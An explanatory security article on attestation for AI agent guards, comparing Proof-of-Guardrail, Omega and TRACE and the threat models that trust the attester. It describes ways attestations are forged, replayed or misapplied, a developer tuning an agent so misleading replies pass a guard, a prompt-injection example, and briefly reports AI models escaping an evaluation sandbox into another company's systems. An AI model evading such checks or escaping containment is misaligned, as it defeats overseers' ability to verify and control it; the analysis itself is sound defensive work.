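# Trust in attestation in AI agent security, and what happens when the attester is compromised

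## What is attestation, and who has to be trusted for it to work?

In computer security, an attestation is a signed statement about a system's identity, state or behaviour that others use to decide whether to trust it. A bank's server might refuse connections from another machine until that machine attests that it runs approved software. Developers now also use attestations for AI agents, where one may be the only evidence a user has that a safety check ran. In that case, the user has to trust the component that made the attestation.

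An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as calling tools, running code, filing documents or moving money. A guard is a component that checks, filters or blocks what goes into the agent, what comes out of it, or what it does. Some guards apply fixed rules, and others use a second model to predict whether a request or an answer is safe. As Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, users of an agent that runs on somebody else's machine cannot verify that it runs a guard at all, so a developer can advertise one and skip it. An attestation can give users evidence that the guard runs, provided they have some reason to trust the attester, the component that produces that evidence.

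### The roles

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It is an informational document, not a standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. RFC 9334 distinguishes the party that produces evidence, the party that judges it, and the party that acts on the judgment.

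| Role | What it does | In the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | A protected virtual machine that runs a guard, with the hardware beneath it |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | Intel, which makes the processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that good software should produce | The team that built the guard |
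| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result | A checking service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A service that holds a database key |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes the evidence can take. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier it trusts. In both models, the relying party needs to trust only the verifier, because it never examines the hardware evidence itself. This is convenient, but it leaves the relying party with no independent check if the verifier goes wrong.

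Birkholz and colleagues also divide the attester into a target environment, which is the software under examination, and an attesting environment, which collects facts about that software and signs them. The scheme assumes the two are isolated well enough that the target cannot tamper with the attesting environment or forge evidence about itself.

### One attestation from start to finish

The strongest common form of this isolation is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's own operating system. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Suppose a company runs a guard in a TDX machine on a rented server, and the guard needs a database key that a key service will release only to the guard's approved version. The sequence below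 follows Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that offer TDX machines.

Attestation begins as the virtual machine loads, when the platform computes a hash of the machine's contents, called the measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the software. The main TDX measurement is 48 bytes long. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for such evidence, describes it as covering the machine's "initial contents".

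Other hardware builds up its measurements in stages. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, keeps registers that software can extend but never overwrite. To record a component with measurement m, the chip computes

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, extended four registers in this way, one each for the firmware, the bootloader, the kernel and the recorded outcome of an agent's action. Changing the outcome afterwards changed the fourth register, and the evidence stopped matching.

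The verifier then sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, as a challenge. Software in the virtual machine passes the nonce to the hardware and requests a report. The report contains the measurements and a "report data" field, which the software can fill with any data, in this case the nonce.

The report then goes to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program running in its own TEE on the same server. This enclave confirms that the report came from that server and signs it with the attestation key, so that outsiders can check it. The signed report is called the quote. To give outsiders a reason to trust the attestation key, another Intel enclave certifies it with a provisioning key that belongs to the platform, as Intel explains in a developer guide. Intel issues the certificate for the provisioning key, so the chain runs from the quote through the attestation key and the provisioning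 key up to Intel's root certificate.

Intel lists four checks for the verifier. It follows the certificate chain to the root, which ties the quote to a genuine Intel processor. It checks whether the platform's security-relevant components are at the expected patch level. It compares the measurement with the reference value, and the report data with the nonce it sent. Some of these checks depend on supporting data from Intel, such as revocation lists, which the verifier must refresh at least every 30 days. Intel leaves the choice of checks to whoever runs the verifier, and some people skip some of them. Sokolov found that a TPM scheme in Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier, never compared the nonce, so it approved an old quote when he presented it again in a new session. He used an emulated TPM, but the omission was in the verifier's code.

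If every check passes, the verifier reports success and the key service releases the database key to the guard. Otherwise, the key service withholds the key, because a relying party should treat the attester as non-compliant until shown otherwise.

A cloud provider can take Intel's role in this example. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out isolated environments called Nitro Enclaves. Their signed document comes from the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* traces the document's certificates to a root that belongs to Amazon and lists the nonce as an optional field. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* adds that an enclave in debug mode produces measurements that are all zeros. These measurements don't identify any software, but a careless access policy could in principle accept them.

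### What a valid quote establishes

A quote with measurement M and report data D, where D contains a fresh nonce, shows only that someone holding a key certified by the manufacturer signed a statement containing M and D after the verifier issued the nonce. If the key has never left its enclave and the hardware measures correctly, then a genuine TEE launched software with the hash M, and software inside that TEE asked for D to be included in the quote. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) carefully limits its claim, saying that passing the checks gives evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE". Looser descriptions are common. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls a quote proof that a device's "current state" is trustworthy, which is an overstatement because a quote identifies the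 software as it was at launch and doesn't show that the software is trustworthy.

A matching measurement shows only that the measured code is the code somebody approved. If the approved program has a bug, the measurement will still match. It will also match if a guard works as designed but isn't very good. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety model, and found that it caught 54% of the unsafe examples. A quote showing that such a guard ran would still be valid. The researchers warn against presenting their own system as proof of safety.

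Time is the subtler matter. The nonce dates the signature, but the measured value may be much older than the signature, often as old as the last boot. To establish that a value is recent, Birkholz and colleagues show, a verifier that relies on nonces would have to test whether

(time since it sent the nonce) + (age of the value when the attester signed it) < threshold.

The verifier takes the first term from its own clock but gets the second from the attester, so the test is useless to anyone who doubts the attester. Even a fresh measurement at launch does not cover what happens to the program while it runs. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer's agent enters the enclave after the measurement. If a flaw in the measured program let that agent execute commands there, the agent could bypass the guard without changing the launch measurement.

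A quote may also fail to show that it came from the specific machine the relying party meant to trust. Intel's certificate covers any genuine Intel platform, including one in an attacker's possession. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a company that may want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

### Where the chain of proof ends

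The trusted computing base of a system is every component whose failure would break its security guarantee. For the guard in the example, it includes the processor and its firmware, the TDX software, the quoting enclave, the secrecy of the attestation key and Intel's process for certifying keys. It also includes the guard's own code, the verifier and whoever supplied the reference values. It excludes the host operating system and, at least in theory, the operator, the party that runs the server. The main reason to use a TEE is to avoid having to trust those two, which means relying on the remaining components instead.

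Attestation can examine some of these components, one layer at a time. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the kernel, and so on. Nothing measures the read-only code itself, which the verifier accepts because the manufacturer vouches for it. In RFC 9334's terms, a component like this, for which no evidence exists, is usually a root of trust. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the term as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary that cites ISO/IEC 11889, the international standard for TPMs, more bluntly describes a component that has to behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

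Adding another checker does not help, because the new checker would also need checking. The same problem arises in the factory, where the key material that protects the delivery of attestation keys must itself have come from somewhere secure. It also arises with the verifier. A relying party can require the verifier to attest its own state first, but then somebody has to appraise that evidence, and if the relying party does so itself, it needs its own trust anchors and reference values. At some point a person or an organisation trusts something without proof. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. In "trusted computing base", "trusted" means that someone has made that choice, whether or not it was a good one.

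"Cannot be detected" applies only within the protocol, where a quote from a subverted root looks like any other quote. Researchers may still discover the subversion by taking the hardware apart or noticing the same key in two places.

### Signed reports without hardware behind them

People also use the word attestation for much weaker things than a quote. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, applies it to technical assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness. In agent systems, the weaker thing is most likely to be a signed log, in which the agent's own software records what it did. Sokolov's objection is that "the witness is also the suspect", since the software being checked writes the record. The signature shows which key signed the record, but not the condition of the machine that held the key.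 An operator could swap the model for a cheaper one or turn off a safety filter, and the log would still be well-formed and correctly signed, but wrong.

An outside observer, such as a proxy that records an agent's network traffic, improves on this because the agent does not write the record. But the proxy can record only what passes through it, and it is one more piece of software that someone could compromise. A report by a second AI agent has a further weakness, since that agent may rely on text the first agent supplied.

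An attestation is therefore best judged by what separates the attester from the thing it describes. RFC 9334 allows a wide range of separation, from two processes isolated by an ordinary operating system to specialised chips that resist physical attack. Hardware attestation is towards the strong end, but a quote combines a measurement of the code, which the hardware makes and vouches for, with report data, which the hardware signs without checking. If a guard writes "request approved" into the report data, the hardware's signature shows only that software in the TEE put those words there, and whether they are true depends on that software.

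### Four ways an attestation can mislead

Forged evidence does not reflect an accurate measurement of the running code. An attacker who steals an attestation key can sign any measurement. An attacker without the key can still produce false evidence by making the hardware record the approved hash while different code runs. An attacker who interferes with key provisioning at the factory may also get the manufacturer to endorse the attacker's own key.

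Misapplied evidence is genuine, but it concerns the wrong moment or the wrong machine. In a replay attack, the attacker presents an old quote from the same attester. In a relay attack, the attacker passes off evidence from one machine as evidence about another. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an IETF draft by individual contributors, explicitly distinguishes the two. A nonce defeats replay if the verifier checks it. It does little against relay, because the attacker can forward the fresh nonce to a genuine machine and collect a fresh quote.

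An attester can also sign false claims even though its key is where it belongs and the evidence is current and about the right system. A compromised guard might report a check that it never ran, or a sound program inside a TEE might copy an attacker's text into the report data. The boundary with forgery is not perfectly sharp, but a forgery defeats the key or the measurement, whereas here both work correctly and the signed claims are false.

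If an attacker replaces the verifier, the quality of the evidence no longer matters. Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime* notes that anyone can verify a quote anywhere, and that this includes the owner of the host operating system, on the host itself. A relying party that accepts a verdict from there is trusting the operator again. Altering the reference values or the policy has the same effect, because an intact verifier will then approve the attacker's software. The quote may accurately show that the wrong guard is running, but the key service still releases the database key.

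## How do guards for AI agents depend on attestation?

A guard can block a dangerous tool call without attestation. If one company runs both the agent and the guard, and nobody else cares about the outcome, the company can check its own settings. Attestation becomes necessary when an outsider relies on the guard, such as a user taking advice from a stranger's agent, a firm about to send staff records to a cloud service, or an auditor reading about a run months later. Three recent designs fit these cases fairly well. Proof-of-Guardrail attests to individual replies, Omega attests to a platform that hosts many agents, and TRACE is a format for records of what agents did.

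In all three, the hardware or the cloud provider signs only a few facts about what it loaded. Software supplies the rest, so it matters which parts of each guarantee rest on the signed facts and which rest on the software.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Besides the developer who skips an advertised guard, Jin and colleagues consider one who misconfigures it or runs an altered version. The developer may also have an honest reason to refuse an audit, since the agent's prompts and settings can be trade secrets. Let g be the guard, A the private agent and x the user's instruction. The user should receive

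r = g(x, A)

which is the reply that A gives while g moderates its intermediate steps and its final answer.

The design separates the public part of the system from the private part. A wrapper program f contains the guard and its configuration, and everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through f. Anyone can read the source code of f. The TEE loads f and measures it, which gives the measurement m. Only then does f take in the agent, as a secret input. The agent therefore has no effect on m, and the developer can rewrite its prompts every day without showing them to anyone. (Loading the agent this late has a cost, which a later section takes up.) For each instruction x, the wrapper runs the guarded agent, obtains r, computes

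d = Hash(x, r)

and asks the TEE for a quote that contains both m and d.

The user then checks the certificate chain, compares m with the measurement computed from the published source of f, and compares d with the hash of the instruction sent and the reply received. The published source shows that f commits to a reply only after the guard has processed it. A matching d is therefore evidence that the guard processed the reply, but only if m correctly identifies f as the program that supplied d. The guarantee depends on one measurement and one signing key, and Jin and colleagues assume that AWS, their cloud provider, handles both correctly.

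They tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and answers messages on chat platforms, inside an AWS Nitro Enclave. In this version, f is the whole enclave image, which consists of a small Linux kernel, libraries and a start-up script. The script isolates the network, registers the guard and starts a local model server. OpenClaw can reach a language model only through this server. The guard runs inside the server and receives every prompt, tool call and answer.

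The researchers tried two guards. Llama Guard 3 classified messages from ToxicChat, a dataset of real user conversations, as safe or unsafe. Loki, an open-source fact checker, picked out the claims in the agent's answers to questions from a second dataset and searched the web for evidence to support them. The table gives the average times.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
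| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's reply (ToxicChat) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's reply (factual questions) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing the attestation took about 98 ms more, and verifying it took about 5 ms. Most of the delay thus comes from working inside the enclave, where encryption and network proxies add time, and very little from the signature. Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. The price difference is larger, since the enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave's machine costs more mainly because a Nitro Enclave has to keep the guard's entire runtime in memory.

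The researchers also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guard's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation document 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should. These are useful tests of the implementation, but each one altered something that a sound measurement, signature or hash is bound to expose. None of them compromised the attester, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker held the signing key or could make the hypervisor report the wrong measurement.

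#### What the proof leaves open

Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each message to a copy hosted by OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models. GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, also ran on an outside service. The measurement covers the code that makes the call, including any check that the right server is answering, but not the model on that server. If the service replaced Llama Guard with a cheaper model, m would stay the same and the quote would still verify. Jin and colleagues explicitly leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside services. So for this guard, "the guard ran" means only that the approved code sent a request to a particular server and acted on the verdict it returned.

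The verdict may also be wrong even when the proof is valid. Llama Guard missed almost half of the unsafe examples, and only 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Loki caught 81% of the false answers, but 29% of the answers it marked as false were true.

A malicious developer can deliberately cause the guard to make errors. Users can verify f only if its source is public, so the developer has a copy of the guard to test against. The developer also controls the agent and can adjust it until its misleading replies pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false advice. They suggest that users should insist on proofs for guards that the wider community regards as good practice, since most users won't assess a guard themselves. That seems sensible, but users then also have to trust the community's judgement of the guard.

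The chat version of the system, which the researchers ran on Telegram, has another gap. The agent requests an attestation by calling a tool with its intended reply. The local server attaches the signed document directly, so the language model cannot make one up. But the commitment leaves out the input x, so someone who later reads a signed "No" can tell that the word passed the guard but not what the question was.

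Also, nothing forces the agent to post the same reply that it handed over for signing. In Jin and colleagues' example conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 into a new crypto token. After an initial "No", the answer in the chat continues with "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the signed text continues with "Do not put the whole". Jin and colleagues may have edited the example for print, but as printed, a user would find the mismatch by hashing the visible answer and would miss it by checking only the signature.

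### Omega

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the attestation covers little beyond the wrapper. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) try to cover much more of what shapes an agent's behaviour. Their example is a compliance application with two agents. An analyst agent summarises private employee data, and a retrieval agent finds supporting documents for it. The analyst depends on an outside company's language model and on an in-house adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model. Both agents call tools that other people run. To trust a summary, the company using the application has to know which of these components were used to produce it.

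The obvious approach is to give every agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues reject it as too slow and too coarse. Such a machine took about 18 seconds to start, AMD's hardware supports only about 500 of them on one server, and the quote describes a single machine image, without separating the components that different suppliers contributed. Omega instead puts many agents into one machine, using AMD's SEV-SNP, the counterpart of Intel's TDX. It separates them with privilege levels that the processor enforces:

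- At the highest level, a small program called the trusted monitor controls the other levels' access to memory.
- The middle level holds the platform software and an orchestrator, which starts the agents and carries their messages.
- Agents and language models run at the lowest level, where they cannot reach the memory of the levels above.

The guard in Omega is a policy engine inside the orchestrator. Whenever an agent calls a tool or another agent, the engine applies the user's rules to the message and either forwards it or returns an error. A rule can name the permitted tools, restrict their arguments, limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. For example, if hidden text on a web page instructs a shopping agent to always buy guitars in pairs, a rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second order even if the model follows that instruction. Attestation plays no part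 in blocking the order, but it lets the user verify from outside that this engine was in place with this policy.

#### How Omega attests to itself

Omega builds its evidence in layers, starting before the user connects.

1. AMD's secure processor measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts. It later signs a report that contains this measurement.
2. The monitor runs a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM chip, to record each component as it loads. The firmware and the platform software have to match reference values stored in the monitor, or the machine stops booting.
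3. The platform software checks an attestation from the graphics processor, an NVIDIA H100 that can also protect its memory, and opens an encrypted channel to it.
4. The user sends a nonce. Omega generates a new key pair and asks AMD's processor for a report whose report data holds the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's attestation and a hash of the new public key.
5. The user checks the reports and measurements, agrees on a shared secret key with Omega and uses it to encrypt all later requests.

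The hash of the public key ties the encrypted channel to the attested machine. Without it, an attacker between the user and the machine could forward a genuine report, substitute their own key and read everything the user sent afterwards.

The user goes through this exchange only once. After that, Omega measures only what is new, which Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. It measures the agent's code, the model and the adapter when it first loads them and keeps the results in protected memory. For each request, it measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines everything into one report with a fresh nonce. This saves considerable time, because attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while the input and output took about 0.2 seconds.

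The tradeoff for this speed is a smaller role for the hardware after startup. AMD's processor attests to the platform, then Omega's own attestation service, a program inside the virtual machine, measures the components and assembles the reports. The model's measurement dates from when Omega loaded it. Bodea and colleagues assume that a validated component keeps behaving as measured, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise.

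Two of their claims are broader than the mechanism supports. They list attestation of the model as the answer to a provider who supplies a model with a backdoor (hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off). A measurement can show that nobody swapped the model for another, but if the provider built the backdoor into the published version, the hash will still match. They also list attestation of tools as the answer to fake or poisoned tools, but the differential report, as they describe it, covers items from the monitor to the user's input and no external tools. A tool on somebody else's server could produce comparable evidence only if that server had its own attester.

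#### What the Tamarin proof covers

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol or proves that none exist in it. The attacker in the model controls the network and can read, change or drop any message. The model also allows for any number of participants and sessions, and includes rules under which a participant leaks all its secrets. Lightly simplified, the property for the initial exchange is

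AttU(U, c, s) ⟹ AttG(c, s) and never K(s)

In words, if user U accepts the key s as a secure channel to an Omega instance with configuration c, then an instance with that configuration really did establish s, and the attacker never learns it. For later requests, the property is

AttD(U, r, d, c) and Req(r, a) ⟹ earlier Exe(d, r, c, a) and never K(r) or K(d)

If the user accepts a result, a genuine instance computed it earlier for that request, using the combination of application, model, data and agent policy that the request calls for. In that case, the attacker also learns neither the request nor the result. Tamarin proved both properties in about 200 seconds.

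This is a stronger result than a list of failed tampering attempts, because it covers every attack that the model can express. But the model assumes that attestation of the virtual machine and the graphics processor works correctly, and that Omega has secure channels to the registry from which it fetches agents and models. The proof therefore shows that the protocol's security properties hold if the hardware's evidence is true. The model excludes attackers who can forge a hardware report. It also excludes bugs in the policy engine, since the properties concern who computed a result, not whether the engine enforced its rules. The researchers also analysed the initial exchange and the later requests in separate models, so the proof does not cover the transition between them.

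The prototype also does not match the system in the proof. It does not yet implement the privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues evaluated it without them or trusted boot. They estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. In their tests, Omega was 5% to 20% faster per step than a design with one confidential virtual machine per agent, and 36% slower on average than ordinary containers, although these figures leave out the time spent computing measurements. The results are evidence that the design would be fast enough, but tests on this prototype could not have shown whether the design's isolation holds against a hostile agent.

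### TRACE

An Omega report goes to a user connected to Omega, but an auditor or business partner might later want evidence from many systems in a form that one tool can read. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed format for this. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page on the main index of Python software, gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments.

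| Part of the record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identity |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | The type of protected hardware and its measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether they were enforced |
| Data class | How sensitive the data was, for example "confidential" |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the log of tool calls and their number |
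| Build provenance | How and from what the software was built |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict, its address and the policy it applied |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public, append-only registry |
| Confirmation key | The public key that goes with the record |

Most of these parts come from existing standards. The envelope is the Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed claims, and RFC 9334 defines the roles.

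A chip has not necessarily vouched for every line of the record, even though the record is signed as a whole and the project describes it as hardware-attested. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) documents the reference implementation, a gateway between an agent and its tools. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent sends each call to the gateway, which can run in a TEE. A policy engine in the gateway allows the call, denies it or blanks out part of it. The gateway then logs the call and the decision. Each log entry contains a hash of the one before, so a later alteration would show. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a TRACE record with a key that, according to AgenTrust, never leaves the TEE.

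The hardware signs a quote about the gateway, and the gateway signs everything about the agent. The gateway also supplies part of the quote. Before it accepts any calls, it hashes its installed code, policy and configuration. On AMD and Intel machines, it puts the digest into the report data, where an altered gateway could write the approved digest instead. To rule that out, a verifier also needs a launch measurement, or a chain of measurements built on it, that covers the program that computed the digest. PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026), an earlier version of the documentation, mentioned only the policy hash and stated that no code ran before the gateway measured it. That cannot be literally true, because the gateway is itself code. The newer text says only that the measurement happens before the first tool call.

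Some valid records are also much weaker than others. The gateway has a software mode for ordinary computers, in which it signs the record without hardware evidence, and an "advisory" mode, in which it logs a forbidden call but lets it through. The sample record has fields for the platform and the enforcement mode, but a reader who checks only the signature and the policy's hash could wrongly conclude that the rules were binding. The sample's appraisal field contains a positive verdict and the verifier's address, but no separate signature from the verifier, so anyone who wants an independent verdict has to ask the verifier or repeat the appraisal.

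A record can cover only what passes through the gateway. According to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), a record from the reference implementation currently covers the tools that the agent called, the policy's decision on each call and the policy that was loaded. By default there is one record per session. Evidence about what the tool's own server did is planned but not yet included. The record does not cover the model either, although the format has a field for a hash of its weights. If the model runs on its provider's servers, a gateway elsewhere cannot measure those weights and can only record information supplied by someone else.

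#### Who wrote it

OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing (running software in TEEs), introduced the TRACE format in June 2026. In August it handed TRACE over to the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation describes TRACE as a joint development by AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) credits OPAQUE with developing it and the others with support. The magazine also reports that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation first named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, then removed every mention of it from their statements.

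AMD and Intel make the processors whose signatures the records rely on, so several of the backers profit if customers come to expect hardware evidence, though this doesn't make the format unsound. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says anyone should be able to produce the evidence for free, while vouching for it at scale would be a commercial service, much as companies now sell certificates for websites. He concedes that such a service would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many organisations produce these records or, more importantly, check them.

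The marketing for TRACE goes further than the documentation. Aaron Fulkerson, chief executive of OPAQUE, says that companies can prove what their AI agents "actually did". The announcement argues for TRACE by citing an incident in which OpenAI's models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, found an unexpected way out of their restricted environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example is awkward because a gateway's log would include the calls that the models made through the gateway but miss whatever they did by another route. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) says, more accurately, that the evidence can show that a given workload ran under recorded conditions, but not that its decisions were correct, safe or legal.

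### Which signature supports which guarantee

The table below shows what each of the three designs depends on, assuming that TRACE's gateway runs in a TEE. Where the signer is software, its signed statements can be trusted only if the hardware evidence for that software is true.

| Design | Guarantee | Attested fact | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The published guard code handled the reply | Measurement m of the wrapper f | AWS |
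| Proof-of-Guardrail | This reply answers this instruction | Hash(x, r), which f computes | AWS, without checking the content |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The safety verdict came from Llama Guard | Only that f contains the code for calling it | AWS |
| Omega | The user's channel leads to a genuine Omega instance | Measurement of the trusted monitor, with the nonce and a hash of the public key | AMD's secure processor |
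| Omega | The approved platform software and policy engine are running | Measurements taken during boot | The virtual TPM inside the trusted monitor |
| Omega | The model runs on a protected graphics processor | The graphics processor's own attestation | NVIDIA's hardware |
| Omega | This model, agent and policy led to this result | The differential report | Omega's attestation service, which is software |
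| TRACE | The approved gateway and policy were in place | Launch measurement, plus a digest that the gateway computes | The processor, without checking the digest |
| TRACE | The agent made these tool calls, with these decisions | Hash of the gateway's log | The gateway's key |
| TRACE | The named model produced the calls | A hash of the weights, which the gateway may be unable to check | The gateway's key |

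## Why do threat models place the attester beyond the attacker's reach, and when is that justified?

A threat model describes the attackers a system should withstand and lists its designers' assumptions. In work on AI agents, those assumptions usually include a trustworthy attester. Five recent papers consider attackers ranging from a careless developer to a hostile cloud operator, but none offers a defence against a compromised attester.

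### What five papers assume

Jin and colleagues distrust the developer but trust AWS with the measurement and the signing keys. They chose AWS because the developer already rents machines from it, so nobody has to bring in a separate auditor. They do not consider a failure at AWS in their limitations section.

Omega's threat model assumes a much stronger attacker. Bodea and colleagues assume that the adversary controls all the cloud's software, including the hypervisor, host operating system, network and storage, and can replay or forge messages. They also assume that the confidential computing hardware works correctly, and they offer no defence against side channels, which reveal secrets through by-products of computation such as timing. They exclude physical attacks too, even though the cloud operator, whom the model treats as a possible attacker, owns the servers.

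The same tension appears in a survey of the field by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. They describe a malicious infrastructure operator as the main adversary that confidential computing exists to defeat, and they give this operator control of the "physical hardware configuration". But they class invasive physical attacks as a residual risk. They also state four assumptions:

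- The hardware measures and attests as its specification requires.
- The measured code is the code that the relying party means to trust.
- The cryptography holds.
- The verifier properly checks the evidence, its freshness and the policy before it releases secrets.

They write that if these fail, the guarantees "weaken accordingly". Most papers are less candid. The phrase fits a side channel that leaks part of a secret, but it is too mild for a forged measurement, which leaves the relying party with no evidence about the code and no sign that anything is wrong.

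*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which an agent declares its task in advance and receives only the abilities the task needs. The paper assumes that an attacker may take over the agent's process completely. The Ghost Kernel, a minimal piece of software beneath the agent, hashes the agent's initial state and anchors the attestation. The paper assumes that this kernel is small enough to verify formally or audit intensively, that the isolation hardware and the cryptography hold, and that policies come from a trusted source. These assumptions are easier to defend than Omega's, because the attacker starts inside the agent and would have to break out of it to reach the attester. However, the design offers much less to an outsider who distrusts the machine's operator, because it treats the operator as a defender.

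*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) seems at first to be an exception, since its threat model includes stolen certificates, malicious insiders and colluding agents. In ATI, each organisation runs a certificate authority that issues identities to its agents. When an agent contacts another organisation, it can also send a signed report of the model, tools and system prompt it is running, which the receiver compares with the approved versions. In the paper's simulation, checks of this kind raised the share of model swaps that ATI stopped from 0% to 100%.

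ATI covers the listed threats less fully than the list suggests. In the "stolen certificate" test, the attacker presented a certificate from an authority that the organisations did not recognise, which is closer to forgery than theft. Nguyen and Husain concede that ATI cannot by itself detect a stolen private key. Collusion failed 31% of the time without ATI and 32% of the time with all its blocking checks on, although ATI flags the pattern for later review. Most importantly, the machine that hosts the calling agent supplies the report on that agent, and ATI cannot tell when a compromised host sends a false report.

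ATI limits the damage from a bad endorser. A certificate authority can vouch only for its own organisation, and in the simulation ATI rejected every certificate that broke this rule. A compromised authority could still issue false identities within its organisation.

The table compares the five. Who holds the attester mostly follows from the set-up, because the researchers seldom spell it out.

| Work | Adversary | Attester | Who physically holds it | What the researchers say about its compromise |
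|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A developer who skips or alters the guard | AWS's Nitro hypervisor | AWS | They trust AWS, and their stated limitations do not cover its failure |
| Omega | Whoever controls the cloud's software | AMD and NVIDIA hardware, then Omega's own software | The cloud operator | They assume correct hardware and do not defend against physical attacks |
| Survey by Forough and colleagues | Four classes, chiefly a malicious operator | The hardware of any TEE | The operator | The guarantees "weaken accordingly" |
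| AgenticOS | A compromised agent, poisoned tools and dependencies | The Ghost Kernel and the isolation hardware | Whoever runs the operating system | Their security claims depend on a trusted kernel |
| ATI | Outsiders, insiders, compromised and colluding agents | The machine that hosts the calling agent | The calling organisation | ATI cannot detect false reports from a compromised host |

### The case for trusting the attester

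Every proof rests on assumptions, and Bodea and colleagues assumed in their formal model that the attacker could not forge AMD's reports. Otherwise, their first security property would have failed at once, and they would have learned nothing about the rest of the protocol. Treating the hardware as trustworthy let them look for flaws everywhere else and leave attacks on the chip to specialists.

A guarantee that rests on a premise can still be worth a lot. Let C be the event that someone has compromised the attester, and F the event that a user accepts a reply that the guard never processed. Then

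P(F) ≤ P(C) + P(F | not C).

The designers of a guard work on the last term. They need the whole right-hand side to be smaller than the risk the user would run by taking the developer's word, so P(C) can be above zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that one developer in ten would skip the guard, attackers have compromised one attester in a thousand, and the rest of the system fails one time in a thousand. Attestation then cuts the risk from 10% to at most 0.2%.

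P(C) is low for many attackers. A remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor cannot physically reach the server's memory chips, and neither can another customer whose software shares the machine.

Trusting the attester is also easier to justify when it has more to lose by cheating than the developer does. An unknown developer caught faking a safety check can return under another name, but a large cloud provider caught signing false measurements would risk its confidential computing business. The provider also usually has no stake in whether a stranger's agent runs a guard. This argument doesn't cover an employee who takes a bribe, because the employee's interests differ from the company's.

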